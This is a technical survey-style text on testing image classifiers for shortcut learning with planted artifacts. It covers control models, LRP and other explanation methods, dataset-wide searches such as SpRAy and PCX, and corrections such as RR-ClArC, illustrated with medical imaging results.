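Accuracy on the artifact test set can fall even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut, because the artifact hides part of the lesion or looks unfamiliar. In an example with coloured handwritten digits from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), the networks scored 98% to 99% on clean validation images, but all of them did worse when every digit had the artifact's colour. In the network whose artifact belonged to the digit 2, the errors didn't seem to concentrate on that digit. From the lower accuracy alone, one might have concluded that this network had learned the shortcut.

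If the changed answers all go to the biased class, that suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because a network might label any unfamiliar picture as melanoma. Comparing the model with a control helps distinguish these explanations. If the timestamp changes 600 of 800 answers to melanoma in the model under test but only 24 of 800 in the control, the spurious scores are 0.75 and 0.03, and about 0.72 is due to what the first model learned from the stamped melanomas. If the timestamp changed 480 of 800 answers in the control, most of the effect would come from the altered picture itself, and the researcher would need a different stamp or position.

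The control can be a model trained without timestamps or one trained with timestamps on 1% of every class (about 203 training images in ISIC2019). The first may respond both to hidden content and to an unfamiliar mark. The second has seen the mark in training but can't use it to predict the label, so any remaining drop should come mostly from hidden content. The difference between the two controls indicates how much unfamiliarity matters. The second control is also closer to the model under test, which has seen timestamps too.

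Pahde and colleagues' accuracies don't include a control model, but they still help rule out covered lesions as the cause of some of the loss. All three networks received the same stamped pictures. If covered lesions affected the networks about equally, they could account for at most 0.30 of VGG16's loss of 0.54, because ResNet18 lost only 0.30 in total. VGG16 also regained much of its accuracy on stamped images after correction, which it couldn't have done if the stamps had hidden the lesions. The losses on the brightened hand images are harder to interpret, because they are so similar across networks that a shared cause, such as clipped bone detail, could explain more of them.

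More recent experiments include a control network trained without the artifact. For example, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes two ResNet-18 networks trained on CheXpert with the same learning rate, one with synthetic shortcuts in the images of the disease class and one without. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers made overconfident predictions in the network trained with shortcuts, compared with the control. The training sets were nearly identical, which makes this stronger evidence than high confidence in a single network, since an easy task can also make a network confident.

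In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained ten VGG-16 networks on ISIC2019, with a black microscope circle added to 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanomas. They first removed the 795 images that already had a real circle, so that the control would have no circles. They measured reliance as the gain in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) when the test melanomas had circles at the same rate as in training. The gain rose steadily from 0.2 percentage points at 10% to 7.0 at 90%.

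These gains look small because only the melanomas change, and melanoma is one of eight classes. A gain of 7.0 points in the average means a gain of about 56 points on melanomas, or 62 on those with a circle, compared with roughly 16 on those with a circle at 10%. The gain per altered melanoma grew about fourfold, much less than the 35-fold rise in the published measure, which also grows with the number of circles in the test set.

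A gain of 62 points also means the network trained at 90% recognised at most 38% of those melanomas without the circle. It had become poor at recognising ordinary melanomas, as Bacha and George's networks had with ordinary dogs. The network trained at 10% probably recognised most melanomas already, which left little room for improvement, so a small gain doesn't rule out strong reliance on the circle. Inserting the circle into images of other lesions would avoid this limit.

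Internal measures also need a control model. Rane and colleagues computed TCAV-based scores for the network trained without circles, using directions estimated from test data in which circles accompanied melanomas. The scores stayed high, although the network couldn't have learned the shortcut. In a similar test with a timestamp that appeared in no training set, one of these methods assigned the timestamp about 9% of the total importance across 18 features, compared with 5.6% under an equal split. The researchers' own method, ICON, estimates how much of a layer's variation each feature explains after accounting for the others. It gave less than 1% in both tests. They still advise confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests, because the method is observational and doesn't change the images.

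ICON found the circle in the early layers of both the control and a network trained with circles on 40% of melanomas, but the circle persisted to the output only in the second. Adebayo and colleagues had found TCAV less prone to false alarms than attribution maps, so its reliability may depend on how strongly the artifact correlates with the class in the images used to find the direction.

Attribution maps also produce false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues put a hospital tag on X-rays of prepubescent children and compared each gradient map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored 0.65 for models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for models that didn't. A relevance share of 0.30 or 0.62 is therefore hard to interpret without a control model's share for the same timestamp.

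### Accepting a testbed as working

Before using a planted artifact to judge explanation or correction methods, a researcher needs at least one model that demonstrably relies on it and one that doesn't. The following checks are a reasonable minimum:

1. The control model performs well on the clean test set, so the host task can be learned without the artifact.
2. The control changes few answers when the artifact is inserted. Adebayo and colleagues' limit of 0.1 for the spurious score is a sensible default, and its accuracy should barely fall.
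3. The model under test moves far more images to the biased class than the control does. A score above 0.85 makes a clear positive case. A lower score can still be useful if the paper reports it and the gap from the control is well beyond the variation between random seeds.
4. The changed answers go mainly to the biased class. If they scatter across the others, the artifact is probably damaging the images.
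5. In a sweep, reliance generally rises with p, and several training runs at each setting give similar results.
6. The researcher reports relevance shares and TCAV scores for both models, with the layer, the output class and the source of the direction. If these measures conflict with the changed answers, the conflict goes into the results and the changed answers decide whether the model counts as relying on the artifact.

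## Testing whether explanation methods reveal the artifact

An explanation method can confirm that a classifier relies on a suspected cue, or it can reveal a cue nobody has thought of. Revealing an unsuspected cue is far more valuable, because a researcher who already suspects a cue, such as a timestamp, can test for it without an explanation method by inserting it into test images and counting the answers that change. Planted artifacts mostly test confirmation, because the researcher knows which pixels to check. A heatmap that does well on such a test may still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

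### Layer-wise relevance propagation step by step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which exposed the watermark in PASCAL VOC, distributes a model's output score back over the input pixels. A toy example is a network with two input pixels, a white one from a timestamp (value 1) and a grey one from a lesion (value 0.5), and two hidden units, A and B.

1. The network computes its score. Unit A adds 1.5 times the timestamp pixel to 1 times the lesion pixel, which gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Unit B takes 2 times the lesion pixel, which gives 1. The melanoma score is 1.5 times A plus B, or 4.
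2. LRP divides the score between the units. A contributed 3 of the 4 points and B contributed 1, so they receive relevances of 3 and 1.
3. LRP divides each unit's relevance between the pixels. The timestamp supplied three quarters of A's value, so it receives 2.25. The lesion pixel receives the other 0.75 from A and all of B's 1, or 1.75 in total.

The two relevances add up to the original score of 4, and the timestamp's share is 56%. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, write the rule for a unit i that feeds a unit j as

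$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where z_ij is what i contributed to j and z_j is the total of all contributions to j.

In this toy network, the timestamp pixel's relevance of 2.25 is exactly how much the score drops, from 4 to 1.75, when the pixel is set to 0. This match is not guaranteed in large networks. For example, if two contributions are 10 and −9, their total is 1, and the rule splits a relevance of 1 into relevances of 10 and −9.

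Several variants of the rule limit this problem. One of them, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_j a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^{+})}\,R_k$$

Here a_j is the activation of the lower unit, w_jk is its weight, and w⁺_jk is w_jk if positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1 and positive activations, the contributions of 10 and −9 become 20 and −9, and the relevances shrink to about 1.8 and −0.8. Another variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator, and LRP-αβ divides positive and negative contributions separately. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* combines several rules, with LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle layers and a third rule near the pixels. "LRP heatmaps" in two papers may therefore show quite different quantities.

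### Scoring a heatmap against the mask

The relevance share is one way to compare a heatmap with the artifact's mask. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes two others, one of which is the pointing game. The pointing game counts a hit when the heatmap's highest pixel lies inside the mask, and the score is the proportion of hits. A randomly chosen pixel would rarely land on a small timestamp, so a high score is unlikely to be luck. But a heatmap could put 1% of its relevance on one pixel of the timestamp, spread the other 99% thinly over the lesion, and still count as a hit.

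Their other score averages the attribution E over the pixels of the mask M:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i E_i M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

This corrects for the size of the mask, so a large artifact doesn't score well just by covering more of the image. But the score depends on the scale of the map, so comparing two methods requires putting their maps on the same scale first.

Pahde and colleagues also used intersection over union. They applied a threshold to turn each heatmap into a binary mask, then divided the area it shared with the true mask by the total area the two masks covered. Of these scores, only this one directly penalises a heatmap for leaving out part of the artifact. Such an omission isn't always a mistake, though. Li and colleagues point out that a good heatmap needn't cover a whole object, because the network may have used only a few parts of it.

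A coarse heatmap can highlight the right corner of an image without showing which feature there matters. Gautam and colleagues examined ProtoPNet, a network whose explanations compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images. Its heatmaps are enlarged from a small grid of similarity scores. On a horse picture with a watermark, the highlighted corner contained both the text and some grass, so the map couldn't show which mattered. When the researchers instead passed the relevance back through the network with LRP-style rules, it fell mainly on the text.

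All of these scores also rise if a heatmap highlights anything that stands out in the image, whether or not the model learned to use it.

### Heatmaps of a watermark that carries no information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a watermark, a translucent logo with text, near the top of some pictures and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, 50% of each had it, so the watermark carried no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

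The networks trained on confounded data did learn a shortcut, as these AUC scores show:

| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks did worse on balanced images than on images without watermarks, probably because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images. Watermarking a random half of the images moves some cats above dogs in the ranking, while removing the watermark from every image shifts the scores more evenly. The networks still used the animals as well as the watermark, though. A classifier that used only the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80 on the confounded images and 0.50 on the balanced ones.

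Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps of the same test images with and without the watermark, using five common methods: LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP. They scored each map by dividing the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of any pixel. A score of 1 means the watermark's pixels are no more important than average. The watermark covered 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, so a score of 2 means it had about 24% of the total importance.

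This ratio was around 2 for watermarked images and around 1 for the same images without the watermark, whichever dataset the network had learned from. If heatmaps tracked information, it should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the choice between confounded and balanced training data explained only 2% to 3%.

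That comparison somewhat understates the effect of training, because it pools images with and without the watermark. The watermark's presence alone explained 61% to 70% of the variation, so the training data explained very roughly 5% to 10% of the rest. That is still a weak signal for someone trying to tell a shortcut from a harmless logo. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any model, also scored higher on images with the watermark.

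Images without the watermark provided a further test. The watermark always appeared in the same place, so its absence indicated "cat" as reliably as its presence indicated "dog". A map that tracked information about the class should have highlighted the empty region too, but the ratio there stayed near 1.

A network can also make legitimate use of a watermark that doesn't predict the label. Suppose one pixel contains the animal's brightness plus the watermark's, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the watermark's. The network can recover the animal's brightness by subtracting the second pixel from the first. Statisticians call the second pixel a suppressor. A heatmap that highlighted it would correctly show what the network used, but a reader would be wrong to take it for a shortcut. If suppression had been the main cause of the high ratios, the balanced networks should have had much higher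 ratios than networks that had never seen a watermark, but their ratios were lower.

### Why bright pixels receive relevance

In the most revealing experiment, Clark and colleagues changed only how the images store colour. They reversed the usual encoding, in which 0 means black and 1 means white, and trained new networks, which classified about as well as the original ones. LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark less importance than the same region without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ continued to highlight the watermark.

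The toy network shows how this can happen. With reversed colours, the white timestamp pixel has the value 0. Unit A can still produce the same result if it uses a weight of −1.5 and adds a constant of 1.5. But the pixel's contribution is now −1.5 × 0 = 0, so LRP gives it no relevance, although erasing the timestamp would still lower the score by 2.25. LRP's basic rule gives a pixel relevance in proportion to its value, so the map depends on which colour is assigned the value 0.

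This suggests an easy check on any heatmap method. Reversing the signs of the first layer's weights and adjusting its constants gives a network whose outputs on colour-reversed images match the original network's outputs on the original images, as long as the padding at the borders is reversed too. Any change in the map then comes from the explanation method. Many programs also normalise images so that zero means an average colour rather than black. The basic rule would then understate the importance of mid-tones instead of dark areas.

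Clark and colleagues tested an artifact that was not confined to one part of the image. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Because lightness had its own channel, they could measure how much importance fell on it compared with hue and saturation, without using a mask.

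This shortcut was much stronger, with the AUC of the confounded networks falling from 0.97 on confounded images to 0.64 on balanced ones. Even so, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of which dataset the network was trained on. Deconvolution came closest to the desired result because it gave lightness slightly more importance in both kinds of altered image, and only in the confounded networks. But it had also highlighted the harmless watermark, so none of the five methods passed both tests.

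### What happens to the earlier conclusions

The heatmap of PASCAL's watermark is weaker evidence than it seemed, because it might have highlighted a conspicuous watermark even if the classifier didn't use it. The conclusion that the classifier relied on the watermark still holds, since erasing the watermark changed the classifier's answers, as did pasting it onto a car.

The PASCAL case also counts against the strongest reading of the new results, that heatmaps show only what is conspicuous. If that were true, the deep network's heatmap should have highlighted the watermark, as the older classifier's did, but it highlighted the horse. The two models had very different designs, so this doesn't prove that heatmaps can distinguish two similar networks when only one of them uses a cue. Clark and colleagues themselves say that information and novelty may also contribute.

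The hospital-tag experiment by Adebayo and colleagues fits the newer results better, because their maps barely distinguished models that relied on the tag from models that ignored it. VGG16's relevance share of 62% on timestamped lesions is harder to dismiss. If the strokes covered 300 pixels, each pixel received about 100 times the average relevance, and even at 3,000 pixels the ratio would be about 10, well above the 2 in the watermark study. But a small opaque stamp may be more conspicuous than a translucent logo, so this comparison can't replace a control model.

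The choice of control matters more for heatmap scores than for counts of changed answers. All five methods assigned the watermark more importance in networks that had never seen one than in the confounded networks. Subtracting the score of an unexposed network from that of a model with a shortcut could therefore give a negative number, as if the shortcut had reduced attention to the artifact. A control trained with the artifact at the same rate in every class avoids this problem.

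Planted artifacts can also make explanation methods look better than they are. A white timestamp on a dark photograph is the most conspicuous thing in the image, so a method that merely highlights conspicuous features would still find it. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative feature blends into the background. A researcher could plant a faint texture alongside an equally frequent, more conspicuous stamp that has no link to the label, and test which one the heatmap highlights more strongly.

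The study tested only one small type of network per task and used default settings for every method. It didn't include the mixture of LRP rules in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which might do better. The researchers kept the defaults deliberately, partly because tuning a method until it highlights the right region requires a mask, which someone looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have. That is a fair objection to tuning on the artifact under investigation, but it's less clear that it applies to settings chosen on one planted artifact and then tested on another.

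### Searching a whole dataset

Carefully reading thousands of heatmaps is impractical, and a single heatmap can't show whether a decision is unusual for its class. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which exposed the padding strips in PASCAL's aeroplane images, groups the heatmaps of one class at a time.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Compare the heatmaps in pairs and link each to its most similar neighbours.
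3. Store the strengths of the links in a matrix A and compute the graph Laplacian, $L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where D holds each image's total link strength. Each group of images with no links to the rest gives an eigenvalue of zero, so several eigenvalues near zero suggest several nearly separate groups.
4. Use the matching eigenvectors as coordinates, group the images, and draw them as points on a flat map.
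5. Look at the pictures in each group and decide whether they share an artifact.

A person has to do the last step, which is slow for a large dataset, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* adds a score, τ, that ranks classes by how cleanly their groups separate. The score compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them, and averages the result over several ways of grouping.

The paper tests τ on its coloured digits. Each of the ten networks was trained on a dataset in which 20% of one digit's images had a distinctive colour. The groups separated clearly for six digits, and for five of those the network's accuracy was below 30% when every validation image had the colour. The sixth was the digit 1, where the colour only mildly affected the network's predictions. The groups did not separate for the digit 8, although its network often classified coloured digits as 8.

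These results partly address the concern about conspicuousness. All ten datasets contained coloured digits, so if the heatmaps had merely recorded the digits' presence, the groups should have separated every time. However, each digit had its own colour, and some colours may have been more conspicuous than others.

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, high values of τ were a good guide to groups that people found suspicious when they looked at the pictures. One group of garbage truck pictures shared a watermark, and the stoles (a kind of shawl) in another group were all on mannequins. But classes with very low scores sometimes had suspicious groups too, so a low τ doesn't show that a class is free of them. A high score can also come from groups that are valid. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups of 32 looked valid, and only the third, which showed men's bare upper bodies, looked like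 a shortcut.

### Looking inside the network

SpRAy treats two heatmaps as similar only if they highlight similar places. A ruler can lie anywhere in a skin photograph and at any angle, so heatmaps that highlight rulers may have little in common. LRP also assigns relevance scores to the units in every inner layer as it works back to the pixels, and those scores can be grouped in the same way. If a unit responds to rulers wherever they appear, it will have high relevance in all images with rulers.

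In another test in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, 25% of the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 had a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels. An outlier score computed from the network's activations, rather than relevance, picked out the altered images no better than chance. The same score worked perfectly on a backdoor version, in which 10% of all images had the patch and the label "airplane". Those images were easy to find because they really showed cats, ships or other objects, while the patched aeroplanes looked like other aeroplanes. The description of the test gives accuracy only on unaltered images, so the first network may never have learned to use the patch.

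Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) look for typical decisions rather than unusual ones. For each image in a class, PCX records each unit's highest relevance anywhere in the image. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these values, describing the images as a few overlapping clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a typical pattern of which units mattered. A researcher looks at images near each prototype and at images that show what its most relevant units respond to. If half of the melanoma images carry a timestamp, one prototype may represent "melanoma because of the timestamp", even though such decisions are not outliers.

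Data-agnostic Representation Analysis (DORA) compares the network's units instead of the images. For each unit, it generates pictures that activate that unit strongly and records how much every other unit responds to them. Units with similar response patterns lie close together on a map, and a researcher inspects those that lie far from the rest. Because the pictures are generated, DORA doesn't need a dataset containing the artifact. Pahde and colleagues also drew a related map from real images, placing units close together if they are relevant to the same decisions.

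### What the searches found in medical data

Pahde and colleagues applied these methods to their planted artifacts and to several accidental ones. They also included recordings of the heart's electrical activity, inserting a constant signal into the first second of one channel for 50% of the patients with an enlarged left ventricle. The table shows what they found when they grouped images by the relevance of inner units, mapped the units by relevance, or used PCX.

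| Artifact | Planted | Groups of images | Map of units | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, HyperKvasir | yes | clear outliers | a coherent group, not clear outliers | clear prototype |
| Brightness, CheXpert | yes | clear outliers | unclear | likely prototype |
| Black circle, ISIC2019 | yes | clear outliers | clear outliers | clear prototype |
| Constant signal, heart recordings | yes | a coherent group, not outliers | clear outliers | clear prototype |
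| Insertion tube, HyperKvasir | no | a coherent group, not outliers | a coherent group | clear prototype |
| Pacemaker, CheXpert | no | clear outliers | clear outliers | no clear prototype |

Each artifact was found by at least one method, but every method had trouble with some artifacts. Brightness was hard to recognise on the map of units because the pictures chosen to illustrate a unit didn't clearly show that it responded to brightness. The affected images still formed a clear group, and PCX identified two units that seemed to respond to them.

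The researchers warn in their main text that a dominant artifact such as the timestamp may not look like an outlier. The detailed results show that this depends on whether one maps the inputs or the model's units. The timestamped images stood out, but the units that responded to them did not. With the constant signal, the units stood out but the recordings did not. Half of the recordings in the class had the signal, so relying on it was normal for that class. One PCX prototype covered 50% of the test recordings, exactly the share with the planted signal.

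Looking inside the network helped to identify melanoma images with rulers in ISIC2019. These images formed a group when the researchers used the relevance of inner units, but were scattered among the rest in a map made from ordinary heatmaps. Images with black circles formed a group with both methods, since the circles always surround the lesion. DORA also found units that responded to rulers, and others that responded to white hair.

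The explanation methods also revealed features that the researchers had not planted. The search for the planted circle turned up a second group of images with a different kind of black circle. Other groups of units responded to a bluish tint, and one PCX prototype for ordinary moles centred on red skin. A dermatologist would need to judge whether these are shortcuts or valid medical signs, because explanation maps can't show which they are.

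The methods were less reliable on a vision transformer. Units in its last layer can have negative as well as positive activations, so a strong activation doesn't simply mean that a feature is present. PCX still found the brightness shift. On HyperKvasir, however, its prototypes were based on valid medical features, and none centred on the artifact. The text describes that artifact as brightness, but HyperKvasir's planted artifact was the timestamp. If this was the network trained with timestamps, PCX missed a shortcut strong enough to reduce accuracy from 0.93 to 0.42 when every test image had a timestamp.

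Once a search has found a few images with an artifact, a concept direction can help find the rest. Pahde and colleagues ranked images by how far their activations lie along this direction. The ranking separated brightened X-rays from the others almost perfectly at every layer they tried, with an average precision of at least 0.97. For pacemakers, the average precision in VGG16 was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth. The rankings also revealed rulers and pacemakers in images that weren't labeled as containing them.

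### Choosing a method for an artifact

Unlike insertion tests and concept directions, these searches can bring a cue to a person's attention without anyone naming it beforehand. They also reduce thousands of images to a few dozen groups, which is an advantage in medicine, where an expert's time is expensive.

But the medical results don't show that someone who knew nothing about the artifacts would have found them. The researchers knew what they had planted, and they highlighted the matching groups. They didn't report how many other groups an inspector would have had to examine, or how often a harmless group looked suspicious. They also didn't run the searches on control models. Since the maps depend on relevance scores, a group of timestamped images might appear even if the network ignored the timestamp.

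A fairer test would have one person plant the artifacts and another search for them. The searcher would receive several models, including some with no shortcut and some trained with an uninformative artifact, and would write down every suspected cue before learning the answers. Inserting each suspected cue into clean images would show which suspicions were right. This test would measure missed shortcuts, false alarms and time spent, which all matter to a hospital deciding whether to use an explanation method.

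For now, the choice depends mainly on where the artifact appears and how often:

- Ordinary heatmaps and SpRAy on those heatmaps suit artifacts in a fixed place, such as a corner timestamp or a circle around the lesion.
- Grouping images by the relevance of inner units is better for objects that move around, such as rulers and band-aids, and for brightness shifts.
- PCX suits artifacts that are common within a class, which an outlier search can overlook.
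- DORA and other maps of units suit artifacts that a person can recognise from example pictures. They are a poor choice for slight changes in brightness.

Very rare and very common artifacts are both difficult to detect. The planted artifacts in these medical searches affected between 10% and 50% of a class, so the results don't show whether 36 timestamped melanomas among 3,618 would be detected. If nearly every image in a class has the artifact, methods that compare images within the class have few clean images for contrast, which is their main source of information. The researcher would have to compare that class with others or obtain images of the same condition from a source without the artifact.

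## Testing whether a correction removes the reliance

After showing that a model relies on a planted timestamp, a researcher can use the same test sets to check whether a correction works. A successful correction raises accuracy on the artifact test set, leaves accuracy on the clean test set unchanged, and lowers the measures of reliance, above all the number of answers that the artifact changes.

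A single measure can mislead. A correction can close the gap between the two test sets by damaging the model's general ability to recognise lesions. Heatmap and TCAV scores can also fall while the timestamp still changes most of the model's answers.

The control model's accuracy on the artifact test set is a realistic ceiling for the corrected model, since the control never learned the shortcut. A copy of the original model, trained further for the same length of time but without the correction, shows how much of any gain comes from the extra training.

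The simplest correction is to delete the affected images and retrain. For the timestamps in ISIC2019, this would remove only 36 training images. Pahde and colleagues (2025) note that changing the data and retraining is effective, but requires the full training set, can be expensive and may discard useful information. Deletion is also impossible if every image in the class has the artifact. Most of the methods below therefore adjust an existing model, and many of them require the direction in the model's latent activations that represents the artifact.

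### Estimating the artifact's direction

There are two common ways to compute a concept activation vector (CAV) from images with and without a timestamp. Let a_i be the activations for image i, and let t_i be 1 if it has a timestamp and 0 if it doesn't. A filter CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates the two groups. With ridge regression, for example, it is the h that minimises

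$$\sum_i (t_i-h\cdot a_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

where b is a constant and λ limits the size of the weights. A pattern CAV reverses the regression and minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert a_i-t_i h-b\rVert^2$$

The filter predicts the label from the activations, and the pattern does the reverse. With a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the average activations of the images with the timestamp minus the average of those without.

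Pahde and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show why the two can point in different directions. Suppose a layer has two units, and a timestamp raises the first by 1 without affecting the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). Skin tone, which is unrelated to the timestamp, shifts both units by a random amount along (sin τ, cos τ). Each unit also has independent noise with variance σ².

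If τ is 45° and σ² is 0.1, the first unit's value has a variance of 0.60 within each group, mostly because of skin tone. A classifier can reduce this by subtracting some of the second unit, which also responds to skin tone but not to the timestamp. The weights that give the smallest variance without changing the distance between the group averages are

$$w\propto\left(1,\;-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}\right)$$

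Here that direction is (1, −0.83), which is 40° away from the true direction. The variance falls to 0.18, and the share of images on the correct side of the boundary rises from 74% to 88%. The tilt therefore helps detect timestamps, just as a suppressor pixel can help classify cats and dogs, but the tilted direction is not the one in which a timestamp moves the activations. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the true direction, (1, 0), apart from sampling error, because skin tone averages out in both groups.

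A correction that uses the tilted direction can fail to remove a model's reliance on the timestamp. Suppose the correction penalises any change in the model's score along (1, −0.83). A model whose score has the gradient (0.83, 1) incurs no penalty, because 0.83 − 0.83 × 1 = 0, yet its score still rises by 0.83 when the timestamp raises the first unit by 1. The correction also penalises a model with the gradient (0, 1), even though that model ignores the timestamp.

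Filters also depend on the scale of each unit. If a researcher multiplies one unit's activations by 10, the timestamp's effect on that unit becomes ten times as large, but the weight an unpenalised logistic classifier gives the unit falls to a tenth. If the true direction and the filter were both (1, 1), they become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which are 79° apart. Rescaling the units before fitting the classifier reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues point out that people often skip this step.

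They also compared both kinds of CAV with the true direction in trained networks, which they knew from the image pairs. Filter CAVs were better at separating images with the artifact from images without it, so they are a sensible choice for finding affected images. Pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction at every convolutional layer of VGG16 on ISIC2019, Bone Age and the synthetic birds, even after the researchers rescaled the activations. They are therefore a better default for correcting a model.

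The quality of the pattern, however, depends on the two groups of images, and Delzer and Bender advise taking both from the same class. If the stamped images were all melanomas and the others mostly moles, the difference between the averages would partly reflect melanoma itself, and the correction would suppress the lesion along with the timestamp.

Small groups also make the estimated direction noisy. With 36 stamped melanomas, the error in each unit's average is about a sixth of its standard deviation. Over 512 independent units, these errors form a vector about 3.8 standard deviations long, which could be a substantial part of the estimated direction. With a planted artifact, a researcher can avoid this problem by averaging a(x′) − a(x) over image pairs. Running the correction with each direction would show whether a poor result comes from the estimate or from the correction itself.

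### How the corrections work

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) works on the pixels. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a small change in the artifact's pixels would change the model's score f. In its simplest form, the penalty for one image is

$$L_{\text{RRR}}=\sum_i m_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where m_i is 1 for pixels inside the artifact's mask and 0 elsewhere. This requires a mask for every affected image. It can't treat a brightness shift, because the mask would have to cover the whole image and the penalty would then discourage the model from using any pixel at all. Even with a timestamp, the mask may cover part of the lesion, and the model would learn to ignore that part too.

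The other methods belong to a family called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). They represent the artifact with a CAV instead of a mask, so they can handle brightness as well as timestamps. They still need labels showing which images have the artifact, at least for a representative sample.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) penalises the gradient along the CAV. If g is the part of the network after the chosen layer and h is the CAV, the loss is

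$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla g(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier example with two units, the timestamp's direction was (1, 2) and the gradient was (0.5, −0.1), so the sensitivity was 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09. Fine-tuning could eliminate the penalty by changing the gradient to (0.2, −0.1), for instance. The model could then still use both units, but a small step along the timestamp's direction would no longer change the score.

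Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) changes the activations instead of the loss. It inserts an extra layer that sets the artifact's component to the same value for every image:

$$a'=a-\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)\,v$$

Here v is the CAV scaled to length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the artifact. In the two-unit example, suppose z is (2, 1). A stamped image with activations (3, 3) becomes (2, 1), which is what it was before the timestamp was added. A tilted CAV would remove only part of the timestamp's shift. If it were 40° off, as in the skin-tone example, 64% of the shift would remain.

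P-ClArC needs no further training if the artifact appeared in only one class, because the model already handles images without the artifact correctly. But in a two-sided design, where 98% of one class and 2% of the other have the artifact, the model may have learned that a missing artifact indicates the second class. Making every image look as if it lacks the artifact would then push them all towards that class. If the researcher does fine-tune, Delzer and Bender advise freezing the layers before the projection. Otherwise the network may learn to encode the artifact in a new direction that the projection doesn't remove.

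Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the same formula but takes z from images with the artifact, so the later layers process every image as if it had the timestamp. At first the model will tend to label them all as melanomas. The researcher then has to fine-tune the later layers, which can't use the timestamp to reduce the loss because it no longer varies between images.

Reactive ClArC applies a correction only to images that meet a condition, such as the CAV detecting the artifact. This leaves most clean images alone, but the model can still use the shortcut on affected images that the detector misses. Since filters are better at detecting the artifact and patterns are better at estimating its direction, it might make sense to use a filter for the condition and a pattern for the correction.

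### Results with RR-ClArC

Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to the networks trained on timestamped lesions and brightened hands. They fine-tuned each network for ten epochs at a tenth of the original learning rate and chose λ from values between 10⁵ and 5 × 10⁹. They repeated this with a pattern CAV and with four filter CAVs, from lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and a support vector machine (SVM).

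The table shows accuracy before and after correction with the pattern CAV. The last column gives the highest accuracy any filter reached on the artifact test set.

| Network and dataset | Clean test set | Artifact test set | Artifact test set, best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.69 | 0.37 |
| VGG16, Bone Age | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18, ISIC2019 | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.60 |
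| ResNet18, Bone Age | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC2019 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.46 → 0.61 | 0.50 |

The correction worked most clearly on VGG16. On ISIC2019, the pattern CAV restored about three quarters of the accuracy the model had lost to the timestamp, while accuracy on clean images fell by two points. By the rough estimate used earlier, the share of images on which the timestamp decides the answer fell from 84% to 18%. The filter CAVs barely helped, although the researchers had selected the same λ of 10⁷ for all five CAVs. If the CAVs also had the same length, the difference must come from their directions. When the researchers repeated the correction at each of VGG16's convolutional layers, the pattern CAV did consistently better at the layers near the output.

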